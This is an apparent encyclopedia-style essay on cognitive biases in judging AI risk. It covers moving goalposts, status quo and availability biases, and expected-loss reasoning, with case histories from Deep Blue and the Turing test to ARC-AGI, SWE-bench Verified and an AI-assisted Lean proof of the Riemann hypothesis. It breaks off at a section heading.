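# Cognitive biases in judging AI risk: moving goalposts, status quo bias and availability

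## What counts as a bias in judging AI risk

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as accuracy or consistency. Someone who guesses too high one day and too low the next makes errors but has no bias. Psychologists have catalogued biases since at least the early 1970s and trace many of them to heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer but sometimes lead to predictable errors. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) put the number of catalogued biases at more than 200 and note that some are the same bias under different names.

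People who are optimistic about artificial intelligence and people who worry about it tend to accuse each other of replacing each test a machine passes with a harder one, favouring or expecting the present state of affairs, and judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Whether an accusation is fair depends on which judgement the accused person made and what standard it supposedly failed to meet.

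### The judgements involved

The term "AI risk" lumps together at least five questions: what AI systems can do today, what they will do in future, how likely they are to cause serious harm, how bad that harm would be, and what anyone should do about it now.

Some claims about AI risk are easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a system can check a claim about its present abilities, often with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Nobody can check a forecast until the date it covers. A probability of harm is harder to check, because one outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. Estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, are the hardest to check, because nobody would be left to check them after an extinction.

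The severity of AI risk depends on what kind of disaster a person has in mind. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists three routes from AI to global catastrophe: more destructive warfare or military escalation, progress in other dangerous sciences too fast for people to understand or govern, and loss of control over a system smarter than its makers. It links the last most directly to extinction. Ranking these outcomes also requires value judgments, such as how much weight to give people not yet born, which no experiment can settle. Deciding what to do then means weighing the drawbacks of each remedy as well.

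A person can judge one of these questions poorly and the rest well. For example, an engineer who badly underestimates next year's systems may still support strict rules because of the harm today's systems already cause.

### Improbable and negligible

The likelihood of a harm and the decision to ignore it are especially easy to confuse. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accuses the journal *Nature* of doing so in a 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Price's principle is that the worse a possible failure, the less probable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. The arithmetic behind the principle is the expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

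$$\text{expected loss} = p \times L$$

Price compares this with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. By the engineers' estimate, the expected loss per launch was 7 × 1/100 = 0.07 lives.

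Price proposes the risk of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. If AI had that chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would be 800 lives (8 billion × 1/10,000,000), more than 11,000 times the expected loss for the shuttle. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, which most people would call improbable, the expected loss would be 8 million lives.

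These products are not enough to decide what to do, because they count only people now alive and leave out the downsides of precautions and any good AI might bring. A precaution that cut a 1-in-1,000 risk by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but if the precaution were a long halt to useful medical AI, it would also cause deaths. The products do show that a risk being unlikely is not enough reason to ignore it.

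Price also argues for an unequal burden of proof. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. With extinction at stake, Price thinks, those who dismiss the danger need far stronger evidence than those who raise it. This seems right for taking a risk seriously, which takes little effort, but less clearly right for expensive measures, because acting on a false alarm would then do damage.

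One objection is that nobody has solid probabilities for AI disaster. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that decision-makers often have only rough expert estimates. Another objection, called Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can veto anything by claiming a large enough catastrophe. To avoid this, *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) requires three things before people act on an expected loss: a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for rival hypotheses that score as high. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. That reply is weaker if vivid stories have inflated those probabilities, so the expected-loss argument doesn't remove the need to examine how people arrive at them.

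Very small probabilities have a trap of their own, because the argument behind them may be faulty. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, provided the argument is sound. If it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a mistake, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 when it does, then the total risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the argument's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

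People make mistakes even when they are highly confident. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time.

### Three biases, in both directions

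Moving the goalposts means changing the criterion for success after someone has met it, so that the success no longer counts. Doing this repeatedly can create a moving-goalposts illusion, in which AI seems to have advanced little because people stop counting each test once AI passes it.

In an invented example of moving goalposts, a critic writes down ten tests of machine intelligence and reviews the list three times over several years. AI passes three of the original tests by the first review, six by the second and nine by the third. But at each review, the critic replaces the tests AI has passed with ones it still fails.

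| Review | Passes on the original ten tests | Passes on the critic's revised ten |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 0 |
| Third | 9 | 0 |

The critic can truthfully say after every review that AI fails everything on the list. The same would be true if AI had not improved at all, or had improved ten times as fast, so the score of zero doesn't show how much progress AI has made.

It is reasonable to replace a test when a machine passes it by a trick nobody foresaw and the test turns out to have measured the wrong thing. It is a mistake, though, to judge the rate of progress by the revised list of tests. The AI effect is a closely related tendency to stop regarding an ability as real intelligence, or as distinctively human, once machines have it. Psychologists have run experiments on whether news of AI progress has this effect.

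The illusion makes AI seem less risky to people who fear it in proportion to its abilities. People can also move the goalposts in the other direction. Someone predicts an AI disaster by a certain year, the year passes without one, and they set a later date without anyone counting the original prediction as wrong. A fixed list of tests can also mislead. An AI that passes nine out of ten may seem close to human ability only because the list omits most of what is easy for people and hard for machines.

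"Status quo bias" can mean a status quo preference, which is favouring an option because it is the existing one, or a no-change expectation, which is predicting that things will stay as they are. A person can easily have one without the other. A translator may be certain that AI will transform the trade within five years but not want it to, while an investor who wants upheaval may doubt that it will come.

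Expecting no change is often sensible, since most weeks resemble the week before. It is a bias only when it leads to systematic errors. Roy-Stang and Davies discuss a similar tendency called normalcy bias, in which people expect events to unfold as they normally do even when signs point to a threat. They suggest that it leads people to underestimate how much AI will disrupt their lives. Expecting no change could equally lead people to exaggerate a danger, if they assumed that nobody would fix today's flaws in later systems.

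A preference for the status quo can favour different AI policies, depending on what a person takes the status quo to be. It works against new rules if they have in mind a world in which companies train whatever models they like, but favours a halt if they have in mind a world run by humans.

The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the standard illustration, from *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words of at least three letters. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people favoured first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that each letter was twice as common in first place. Their explanation is that "road" comes to mind more readily than "carpet", and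 people mistake that ease for frequency. They add that the shortcut generally works because common things are easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, repeated an earlier criticism of this famous result. Of the 20 consonants, 12 are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, but Tversky and Kahneman tested five exceptions. A person who knew only this general pattern would get all five wrong without relying on ease of recall.

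In three studies with German speakers, Sedlmeier and colleagues used a wider set of letters and compared the first position in a word with the second. They directly measured how easily words came to mind by counting the words people could produce in ten seconds and timing how fast they found a single word. For every letter, words with the letter in first position came to mind at least as easily as words with it in second position, so anyone relying on ease should never have favoured second position. People's judgements mostly followed the true proportions, though they overestimated the low ones and underestimated the high ones.

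FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful 2016 replication of the original error with about 2,900 people. Their average answer leaned towards first place by half a standard deviation. People do misjudge these letters, but it remains open whether ease of recall is the reason. None of these studies was about AI.

With AI, the heuristic could again lead people to underestimate or overestimate risk. Yudkowsky suggests that people underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never been through one and so has no example to recall. He also complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films, in which machines make war on people, almost as if they were a historical case. Roy-Stang and Davies add that repetition could make people complacent, since they may believe a company's claim that its products are safe just because the company repeats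 it often enough.

### Standards for calling a judgement biased

The most natural standard is accuracy against outcomes, but applying it takes many judgements. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen. If thirty happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low, but a single surprise is almost no evidence of error. This standard suits short-range forecasts of AI progress, because many of them can soon be checked, but it can't directly test estimates of the probability of extinction.

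Judgments can be checked for consistency without knowing how events turned out. Yudkowsky describes a test that Tversky and Kahneman ran on professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group judged the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave significantly higher probabilities. But both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension. The AI counterpart, which Roy-Stang and Davies suggest testing, would be to rate "company Z will build human-level AI" as likelier than "someone will build human-level AI". Inconsistent answers show that at least one is wrong, but not which one to correct.

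Under the remaining standard, a judgment is biased if irrelevant facts affect it. The usual example is anchoring, in which a number or example people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

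The number a wheel lands on is plainly irrelevant, but relevance is harder to judge in some AI cases. A film about killer robots is hardly evidence of anything. A news report of a real AI failure is some evidence, and a reader who becomes more worried after seeing it may be reasoning well. The dispute is then over how much the report should have changed the reader's estimate.

A preference for the status quo can't be tested for accuracy, because it isn't a prediction. To detect one, an experimenter has to offer two groups the same options, change only which option is the status quo, and see whether the groups' choices differ.

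### Why naming a bias refutes nothing

Calling a belief biased is a claim about how someone came to hold it, and the belief may still be true. A person who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* has a poor reason, but the film did not change the size of the danger. Yudkowsky uses the example of an asteroid strike. A critic may find a novel about one overwrought, but estimating the annual probability of a strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record. Yudkowsky advises showing the factual errors first and, if there are none, asking why the psychology would matter.

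Evidence of bias can show how much weight a judgement deserves. Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% after watching a frightening film, and a similar group that watched nothing puts it at 15%. The film then accounts for five percentage points. Correcting for its effect is a reason to lower the estimate to 15%, but not to zero, and separate arguments are still needed to support the 15%.

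Each of the three biases can push perceived risk up or down, so a debater can nearly always find one that fits the opponent. Yudkowsky cites experiments by Taber and Lodge, who gave students political arguments to evaluate and found that the more knowledgeable ones were more prone to biased evaluation, apparently because they could find more objections to whatever they disliked. Learning a list of biases could do the same harm. Yudkowsky recommends inspecting welcome ideas as hard as unwelcome ones. As an example, the chapter cites Yudkowsky's own earlier estimate of a 90% probability that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, which Yudkowsky had come to regard as "complete gibberish".

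### How much of this anyone has tested on AI

Yudkowsky's chapter covers more than a dozen biases, with evidence from flood plains, insurance and birds drowning in oil ponds, but he states that there was not yet any experimental literature specific to existential risk. To extend his work to AI, Roy-Stang and Davies started from existing lists, including his, and dropped the biases for which they found less convincing evidence or no meaningful AI example, which left about twenty. For most of these, they describe how the bias might mislead developers, officials or the public, collect remedies (largely from research in other fields), and often outline an experiment, though they did not run any themselves.

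A bias on either list therefore has some evidence behind it and a plausible connection to AI, but the evidence may come from a very different setting. For example, psychologists have found in about 200 experiments that repeated exposure to a thing makes people like it more. Engineers might likewise grow fond of a system after months of work and trust it too much, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

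Both reviews cover availability. Neither has a separate entry for moving the goalposts or status quo preference, although Roy-Stang and Davies include normalcy bias, which is close to the expectation that things will not change. One of their proposed experiments would show one group a headline in which experts put the risk of extinction from AI this century at 1 in 10, show another group the same headline with 1 in 10,000, and compare how each group's feelings about AI change.

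## The history of tests that machines passed and people replaced

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a plan for a chess-playing computer. He noted that most people believed skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck describes how critics met each success in AI, beginning with simple games such as checkers, by objecting that it was not thinking. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this habit Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and stated it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People usually credit John McCarthy, who gave the field of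 AI its name, with a similar complaint that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more.

Tesler's wording and Hofstadter's describe different habits. Hofstadter's is about what people call "AI". Software that reads printed text or transcribes speech was once central to AI research, and most people now think of it as ordinary engineering. Someone who stops calling it "AI" may not have changed their view of what machines can do. When funding was scarce, even researchers avoided the label because it put off funders. Tesler was talking about intelligence itself, and changing that definition can hide progress.

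Hofstadter also suggested why people do this. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, he thought people demote an ability to "merely mechanical" to keep humanity special. The psychologists Santoro and Monin have since run experiments on this idea, but the historical record mostly shows what people said and when, rather than why.

### Sorting the good revisions from the bad

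People can have good reasons for dropping a test, so a long list of dropped tests proves little by itself. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on AI progress, borrows a way of sorting these cases from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When facts conflict with a theory, scientists nearly always change something to save it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if such changes also yield new, testable predictions, and degenerating if they only explain the conflicting facts away.

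The essay's good example is Neptune. Astronomers saw Uranus straying from the path that Newton's theory gave it. They kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was tugging on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found it. The bad example is the old astronomy with Earth at the centre, whose defenders accounted for the planets' motions with epicycles, small circles riding on larger ones. Epicycles could fit the motions already on record but never led anyone to a Neptune. (Historians doubt the popular story that astronomers kept piling on more of them, but the contrast doesn't depend on it.)

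The criterion can take a long time to apply. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. The idea seemed as reasonable at first as Neptune had, but nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

Anyone who replaces a test of intelligence after a machine passes it is relying on a theory about what the machine still lacks. A critic who says that a chess program wins by a method useless for anything else is predicting that the program will fail at other tasks, which anyone can test. If the critic says only that chess never really counted, there is no prediction to test.

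It also helps to ask whether anyone stated the new standard before the machine passed the old test. If someone did, the critic can't have made it up to avoid conceding, though it may still be a poor standard. The last question is whether the old test was faulty. If it was, critics are right to drop it whatever their motives, but the replacement may also be faulty.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second. People had long treated chess as a measure of thinking, but after the match it quickly became less important in discussions of intelligence, according to Scientific American.

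In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program that could would have general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, a year before it won a match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He had published his prediction and he admitted that it had failed, which is more than most people accused of moving goalposts have done, even though his new view of chess sounds like a perfect example of the AI effect.

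His new view also had a good argument behind it. Before computers, only people could play chess, and they could also do a great deal else, so it was natural to assume that chess needed a general mind. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, points out that only a working chess program could reveal another way to play. The old test measured chess skill well but was a faulty test of general intelligence.

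McCarthy's objection was different. Reviewing a book about Deep Blue for *Science* in 1997, he returned to an old comparison, which he had been using since at least 1990, between chess in AI and *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. He complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. He wanted programs that understood positions and so needed far less calculation. He was hardly defending human uniqueness, since he had spent his career trying to build machines with human-level intelligence.

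His complaint also implied the testable claim that a program could play at champion level with much less search. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the leading conventional chess program while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with its opponent's 70 million. This is about as close as arguments over AI tests get to the prediction of Neptune, which astronomers confirmed by observation.

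People had reason to stop treating chess as a test of intelligence, but anyone who concluded that Deep Blue taught them nothing was wrong. Its win showed that a well-informed person could badly misjudge what a machine needs to beat people at something. This matters for AI risk because a machine may not need to think like people to outdo them at a dangerous task.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which.

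Before running the full version, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran studies in which each judge talked to only one partner, either a person or a machine. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), judges judged the best-performing version of GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games and real people to be human in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54% and 67%.

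*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's three-party design. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, a judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine side by side and then had to pick the human. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine half the time.

| Machine | Share of games in which judges picked it as the human |
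|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a page of instructions telling the model to behave like a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who types short replies with some slang and doesn't know much. With it, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* announced the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and mentioned a separate replication with 15-minute conversations. In it, Bergen said of the Turing test that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

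Bergen's view that the Turing test measures something other than intelligence is less suspicious because such doubts were raised before a machine passed it. Philosophers had argued since the 1960s that people are too quick to see a mind in a simple machine, and the 2023 paper mentioned the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" when GPT-4 was still well short of the human score.

The results are even better evidence that the score doesn't measure how much a system can do. GPT-4o could write software and explain physics, yet it did no better than ELIZA, which understands nothing. Without its persona, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better than ELIZA either. Judges asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games, while they made small talk in 61%. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who decided a partner was human because that partner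 didn't know something. The human players also lost 73% of their games against GPT-4.5, and nobody concluded that they were less intelligent.

Jones and Bergen argue that the models couldn't have won by superficial tricks alone, because a model had to seem more human than the person beside it. They also found that many of the judges who chose ELIZA did so because they didn't expect an AI to be so sarcastic or rude.

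Scientific American cites the muted news coverage of GPT-4.5's success as a sign of shifting standards, and suggests that today's systems would have alarmed people in the 1990s. That may be right, but nobody can check it, and the coverage could also have been muted because many people had stopped trusting the test long before. The argument about intelligence is only partly relevant to judging risk, because a system that can pass for a stranger in a text chat is useful to a fraudster whether or not it is intelligent.

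### ARC-AGI, versions 1 to 3

In 2019, the researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. To measure it, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. People find the puzzles easy. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, has replaced the test twice.

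| Version | Released | What it tests | Early AI score | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Working out a rule from a few examples | About 5% | About 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Combining several rules and interpreting symbols | 24.03%, best in the 2025 contest | 91.25%, best in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring a game with no instructions | 0.43% in spring 2026 | In November 2026, 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one |

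*Summits and Goalposts* gives the figures for version 1 and the early score for version 3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the contest results and the 100% figure. The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved both November scores. The contests allow only systems that run offline on modest hardware, so their winners trail the big commercial models. According to *Summits and Goalposts*, those models needed about a year to approach human level on version 2.

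These replacements do well on Lakatos's criterion. The essay compares each version to announcing in advance where the planet should be, because ARC Prize says what current systems lack and publishes tasks that let anyone check. Chollet's definition has also stayed the same since 2019, while the tests have changed. A suspicious reader could call version 2 a rescue, because it came out a few months after OpenAI's o3 model had beaten the human baseline on version 1. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* openly says that the series exists to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning, and that the tests have to advance as AI does.

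A series with that purpose measures progress poorly, because each new version is designed to start with low scores, below 1% for version 3. How long each version lasted gives a better idea of the pace. Version 1 lasted about five years and version 2 about one. Version 3 lasted less than six months before GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the November model, scored 99.9% on the adapted setup on 3 September.

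That September score started an argument about whether the model or its setup deserved the credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credited the harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. This resembles the argument over whether GPT-4.5 or its persona passed the Turing test.

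Crediting the harness for a score matters when comparing models, but much less when judging what AI can now do, because people use models with harnesses. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 on version 3's public leaderboard with an open model running offline on a single graphics card, and attributed the result to many design and training choices together. Even the lower score of 62.7% is far above the 0.43% of a few months earlier.

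People who treat the September score as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are also moving the goalposts, but closer. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the big AI companies, responded on the day of the result to claims by OpenAI's Greg Brockman about the model being AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the score impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. His refusal to concede was respectable. ARC Prize never said that passing version 3 would amount to AGI, so he wasn't withdrawing a promise, and he named a kind of task on which he could turn out to be wrong.

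### SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes a test stops giving reliable results. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software project and a description of a bug, then runs automatic tests on the model's fix. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software developers had screened 500 tasks from an older benchmark to remove unfair ones. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

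Contamination, which means that a model has seen the problems beforehand, makes the model look better than it is, while faulty tests make it look worse. If 50 of the 500 tasks had tests that rejected correct repairs, a programmer who hadn't seen the expected answers could score about 90% at best, and a model that scored 95% would probably have learned some of those answers in training. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more contamination and less skill.

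This is the easiest of the five cases to defend. Other programmers can check a faulty test for themselves, so nobody needs to trust OpenAI's motives. The contamination claim can also be checked, because if it is right, models should do worse on fresh problems of the same difficulty. Motive could still affect which benchmarks get audited, and one that machines keep failing might contain just as many bad questions.

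Dropping a broken benchmark removes some evidence about AI's ability to program, but it doesn't show that the ability was never there. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from the benchmark's flaws that the progress was fake.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accepted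 it.

Alpöge did not release an explanation that people could read. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000.

The mathematician Kit Yates thought people would look back on AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental pursuits. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) likens it to Move 37, the AlphaGo move that astonished Go players in 2016. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede disagree with him about what the result is worth. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be something mathematicians can grasp and pass on to each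 other, and that part of its value is that in principle anyone with the training can go through it and be convinced without taking somebody else's word.

The magazine's introduction to their article advertises "a radical new definition" of proof. The definition isn't new, so this isn't a plain case of moving the goalposts. Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the business of mathematicians is to advance human understanding. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the result and arose because people wanted a proof they could understand. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, took up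 the same idea in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), seven months before the Riemann proof. He describes a theorem of his own that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts to express it.

So the standard passes the test of timing, but its rival is old as well. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, goes back to David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, under which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. The Riemann proof satisfies that definition, and De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard formal proof as the gold standard.

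Mathematicians also disputed Thurston's standard when he stated it. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget he was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that he delivered "a grand insight" without publishing the full proof. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warned that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power shouldn't generalise from what was enough for him. Critics now fault machines for the opposite, giving a complete proof without insight. With two old standards to choose from, people can nearly always find one that the latest result fails, so they don't need to invent a new one.

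One way around this is to look at what people expected beforehand. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes a summer 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, urged his colleagues to put less weight on finding proofs first and more on digesting them. Tao therefore held something like the intelligibility standard before November. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* collects his forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis itself. In March Tao thought that solving such a problem would probably take a new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. In October he said that it was beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Whatever one thinks proofs are for, AI far exceeded an expert's expectations about whether it could do this at all.

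Zador, a neuroscientist, likens Claude's approach in the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's brute force, with Claude searching a vast tree of possible arguments. People could dismiss Deep Blue because its method was of no use outside chess, but that objection seems weaker for the proof. Zador's own rough, automated analysis suggests that the proof draws on 12 of 35 fields of mathematics, more than any of the four other proofs he mapped.

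The intelligibility standard predicts that nobody can apply the proof's central idea to the next problem until someone supplies the missing explanation, which *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls an "understanding debt". That prediction will have failed if AI systems start using the idea on other problems while people still can't follow it. Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a collaborative project whose goals include a proof that people can read. This could take a long time. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) notes that people are still looking for a proof that explains *why* four colours are enough.

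Yates is mostly talking about what AI can do, while the two philosophers are talking about what mathematicians want from a proof, so both could be right. Bias would come in only if someone inferred from "this isn't the kind of proof we value" that "AI hasn't advanced much". The magazine's introduction comes close to this when it concludes that mathematics is not under threat after all. A system that produces correct results its users can't follow is, if anything, a more worrying risk than one whose work they can check.

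### What near misses reveal

The best defence of changing a standard is that people often don't know what their standard is until something almost meets it. *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example from a graduate seminar on friendship with chatbots. The question was why a chatbot couldn't be a friend if people can have real friendships entirely by text. A student who had made such friends online realised that they had always assumed, without saying so, that they would meet if one of them was travelling nearby. Finding out that a friend had been a short drive away and never got in touch would hurt. Nobody had listed willingness to meet as a condition of friendship, because with human friends there was no need to.

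With some problems, such as building a self-driving car, people can see the full difficulty only after solving part of them. *The AI Progress Paradox* observes that nobody could learn how much trouble windblown rubbish would cause until the cars could stay in their lanes, and that nobody seems to have foreseen people disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The same may be true of defining "human-level AI". The phrase was good enough when such AI was remote, but it is less adequate now that companies write AGI into contracts.

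Anybody can claim, after the fact, to have held a criterion all along. One way to check is to see whether people apply it to other people. The student's criterion does well, since the hurt would come from a human friend's behaviour and has nothing to do with machines. The demand that a mathematician explain a proof to colleagues also does well. A demand that a machine never make a silly mistake before it counts as intelligent does badly, because no person would meet it.

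A revealed criterion can also lead people to expect too little. In the GPT-4 era, *The AI Progress Paradox* attributed the model's exam results to shallow reasoning plus an enormous store of knowledge, put AGI decades away, and warned against assuming that such models would soon manage large, open-ended creative work. The diagnosis was sensible and came with a forecast that people could check, a form of argument Lakatos would have approved of, but the Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with that forecast. A good reason to discount a machine's last success is not much help in predicting how soon the next one will come.

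### Why famous cases can't show how common the bias is

People remember these five cases because somebody argued about them. Few people write about a test that a machine passed and everyone accepted, or one that engineers quietly retired because every model scored 99%. If people had replaced 100 tests and only 5 of the replacements were attempts to avoid conceding, a writer looking for moved goalposts could still fill a chapter with those 5. The chapter would read much the same if there were 60, so readers couldn't use it to judge how common such attempts are.

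The record also combines the views of different people. One sceptic might think that chess requires a mind, another that conversation does, and a third that mathematical proof does. If the first quietly concedes in 1997 and the second in 2025, a newspaper reader who hears only from the sceptics who are still arguing will get the impression that "the sceptics" keep changing their test, although none of them did. Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is unusual because his views before and after are both on record.

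No one in these disputes measured whether changing a standard altered how dangerous people thought AI was. To find out how often people change their criteria because a machine has met them, a researcher would need to compare answers to the same questions from people who have heard about the machine's success and similar people who haven't.

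## Experiments on how news of AI progress changes people's criteria

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran this kind of comparison at Stanford University. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, traces their interest to when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. Santoro noticed that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and steered the conversation towards what AI couldn't yet do. In 2023 he and Monin published *The AI Effect*, which reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They asked what is essential to being human rather than what counts as intelligence.

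### The 20 attributes

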